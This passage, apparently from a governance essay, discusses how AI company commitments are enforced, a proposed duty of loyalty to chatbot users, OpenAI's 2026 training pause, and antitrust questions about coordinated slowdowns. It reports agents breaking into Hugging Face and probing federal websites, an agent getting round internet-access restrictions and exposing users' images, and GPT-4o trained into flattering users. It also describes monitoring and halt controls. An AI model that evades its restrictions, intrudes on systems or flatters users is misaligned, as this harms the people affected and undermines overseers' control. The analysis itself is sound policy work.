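| OpenAI's published plan for catastrophic risks | California's attorney general, under a state law called SB 53 | Penalties of at most $1 million per violation |
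| The duty to balance profit and public benefit | Shareholders with 2% of the company, or $2 million of shares once it is listed | Directors choose the balance |
| OpenAI's agreement with California | California's attorney general | Most directors sit on both boards |
| Anthropic's trust | The trustees | A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust |

Users can't enforce any of these commitments directly, but a stock market listing makes it easier for shareholders to sue. At a valuation of $1 trillion, the 2% stake needed to sue an unlisted OpenAI would be worth $20 billion. If OpenAI were listed, $2 million of shares would be enough, which a pension fund could easily hold.

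Management also keeps a good deal of discretion. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its plan for catastrophic risks as of April 2025, an internal group of safety advisers recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders can accept or reject the recommendations. A board committee oversees those decisions.

Legal power may also be hard to use. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Altman and rehired him within the week (Parekh, 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*). The directors had the legal right to dismiss him, but nearly all the staff threatened to leave. There is no public record of either the foundation's committee or Anthropic's trust stopping a profitable release. The threat of a veto may have changed some plans without outsiders knowing.

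### A duty of loyalty to users

A fiduciary is someone who has power over another person's interests and must use it for that person's benefit, as a trustee does. Lange argues that a company owes its users duties of this kind if they come to rely on its assistant over weeks or months. He presents these as moral duties that a company should build into its organisation. A legislature could turn them into legal ones, but he doesn't propose a new right to sue.

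The duty of loyalty would allow a company to make a profit, but not to let its interest in engagement shape a chatbot's behaviour at the user's expense. A trustee who puts the trust's money into a venture she profits from has broken her duty even if the investment does well, because her judgement was compromised. Similarly, a chatbot company could breach its duty without anyone proving harm. The main obstacle to holding a company responsible for flattery is proving what the flattery caused, and a duty of loyalty would remove that obstacle.

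Lange sees no conflict in training on signals that track real benefit to users. Satisfaction ratings are an imperfect guide to that benefit, so relying on them is at first only a mistake. It becomes disloyal if the company learns that the ratings mislead it and doesn't fix the problem because doing so would reduce engagement. By this standard, adding thumbs-up ratings to GPT-4o's training in April 2025 was probably incompetent. Keeping them in the same form after the flattery came to light, in order to hold on to users, would have been a breach of loyalty.

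Lange would separate product decisions from revenue by taking control of training, testing and safety thresholds away from the teams responsible for retention. Independent reviewers would check whether the training serves users' interests, and the company would record its reasons for each decision. If OpenAI had followed these rules in April 2025, a team with no growth target would have decided whether to release the flattering version of GPT-4o, and if anyone had overruled that team, a written record would show why. OpenAI has since promised to let behaviour problems block a launch, but it has not announced a separation of this kind.

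Commercial interest is harder to separate from a chatbot's behaviour than from financial advice. A bank can pay its advisers a fixed salary so that commissions no longer affect what they recommend. A chatbot company may train its product on people's reactions, which builds its commercial interest into how the product behaves. Lange's rule is that a company must eliminate a conflict if it can, neutralise it if it can't, and stop the activity if it can do neither. Applied strictly, the rule could end training on signals such as Meta's hearts, which the company chose partly because they predict retention. It should not stop companies from measuring usage, because they sometimes learn from a drop in use that a product has got worse, as Meta did with the twelfth version of its AI characters.

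Lange's duty of good faith causes a different problem because it can rule out changes meant to help users. He imagines a developer that makes its assistant challenge users more often because it believes this is good for them. The developer announces the change in advance and accepts lower engagement. Lange still considers it a breach to simply impose the change, because users never agreed to the developer's view of what is good for them. He thinks the developer should first justify the change to an internal review and, where possible, leave users a choice. Changes that the law requires or that prevent abuse are exempt.

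The two duties conflict in the case of GPT-4o. Loyalty counts against training the model to flatter people, and good faith counts against removing the flattery without asking them. The argument from good faith seems weak here, because an attachment the company created by breaking its duty of loyalty shouldn't give it much reason to keep the product as it was. Lange's requirements of advance notice and a transition period are easier to accept, and would have helped the people who lost GPT-4o overnight.

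Lange also acknowledges an objection that the legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen raised against similar proposals for social media. Directors already owe duties to the company and its shareholders, and a duty to users could conflict with these. Public benefit corporations reduce this problem, since their directors may weigh other interests, but don't remove it. Loyalty to users also does little to protect other people, since an assistant can be loyal to its user while helping them break into someone else's computer. The duty therefore addresses user harm much better than misuse risk.

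### OpenAI's training pause

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026. It had already slowed down that summer, after its agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one type of training, a delay to the company's largest planned training run, and new security work that came at "great cost and delays to frontier research".

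The September pause followed further incidents. In one, an agent training on search tasks got round OpenAI's restrictions on internet access and reached a public chatbot service, which exposed users' images, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车* (2026), summarising TechCrunch's reporting. OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). The company said it would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again.

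No regulator is known to have ordered the pause, and OpenAI says it put the company at a real competitive disadvantage. OpenAI probably did lose ground, since other developers could keep training, but how much is uncertain. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that earlier in September OpenAI was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. The pause would have eased that shortage if some of the idle training chips could serve customers, but OpenAI has not published how it used them.

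The pause is also weak evidence of what OpenAI would do without outside pressure. California was investigating the Hugging Face attack, lawmakers were calling for a slowdown, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Another break-in could have hurt it far more than losing 11 days of training. A company that cared only about its long-term profit might well have done the same. The pause shows that OpenAI will accept a visible short-term loss when a failure is public and the next one could be worse. It is little guide to how the company would handle slower harms such as flattery, because the pause concerned the control of agents, and ChatGPT remained on sale throughout.

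The lasting changes may matter more. OpenAI estimated in August that its new monitoring system used about 20% as much computing as the work it monitors. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI won't bill customers for it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes training without live internet access and a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Managers could reverse these measures, but a missing internet connection is harder for an engineer in a hurry to ignore than a written policy.

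Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026) reports that Anthropic later postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its safeguards. No accident prompted the delay, so it is somewhat better evidence of commitment to safety than a pause after a scandal. However, outsiders can't tell whether the model would otherwise have been ready to train in November, and Anthropic announced the delay alongside a call for laws that would slow its rivals too.

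### Asking for rivals to be bound too

A company that slows down alone may lose customers to a less careful rival, a collective action problem that Askell and colleagues described. OpenAI may adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to a clause in its 2025 framework quoted by AI News. The clause makes this pressure explicit, but it also means that one careless company could weaken the commitments of a more careful one.

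Amodei (2026) believes that one company's good practices can also spread to others. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he recalls asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. He says those companies then took more interest in the practices. He still wants a law, because commercial pressure discourages such practices. His proposals include outside audits, evaluators who work inside each company, and limits on how fast AI may improve itself.

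OpenAI made a similar request on the same day. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a limit on how far AI may exceed human abilities, which would change as safety improves. A week earlier, Stanciuc (2026) had reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Jakub Pachocki wanted to base shared limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Pachocki concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses some of the gains from reasoning. Without a consistent measure, a shared limit would not bind the companies.

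Critics see a commercial motive in these requests. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that competition makes AI more dangerous but notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to list its shares. Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, argues that Anthropic needs to keep an effective oligopoly. If every company slows down equally, the leader keeps its lead. The proposal may still be right, since a rule can help both the public and the company that asks for it, but the benefit to the leader is a good reason to have someone else set the pace.

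Companies that agree to slow down may break antitrust law, which forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they sell. Arguing that such an agreement improves safety is a poor defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, although the society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe work. According to the Associated Press, Amodei therefore asked the government for a narrow waiver for talks about safety, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one.

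On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. The timing of the statements lends the claim some support. Parekh notes that Amodei published his first essay on a Saturday morning, and that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had endorsed it by that night. But supporting an idea in public is different from agreeing to carry it out, and the companies did not slow down together. American law also generally protects competitors who jointly ask the government for regulation. The lawsuit could still discourage private safety talks, because lawyers tend to advise silence while a case is open.

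Opinion is divided on whether to give AI companies an antitrust exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for one "a ruse". When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance seems the better first step because it could make clear that companies may share accident reports and testing methods, without permitting them to agree on prices or release dates.

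A waiver would also do less than its supporters may hope, because it would let companies make an agreement but would not punish any that broke it. A law with penalties, by contrast, would make carelessness less profitable. The laws Amodei and OpenAI have asked for target powerful models, where a rival's recklessness could hurt everyone, including them. Neither has proposed a comparable limit on flattery or on designs that encourage dependence, which they and their rivals might all profit from.
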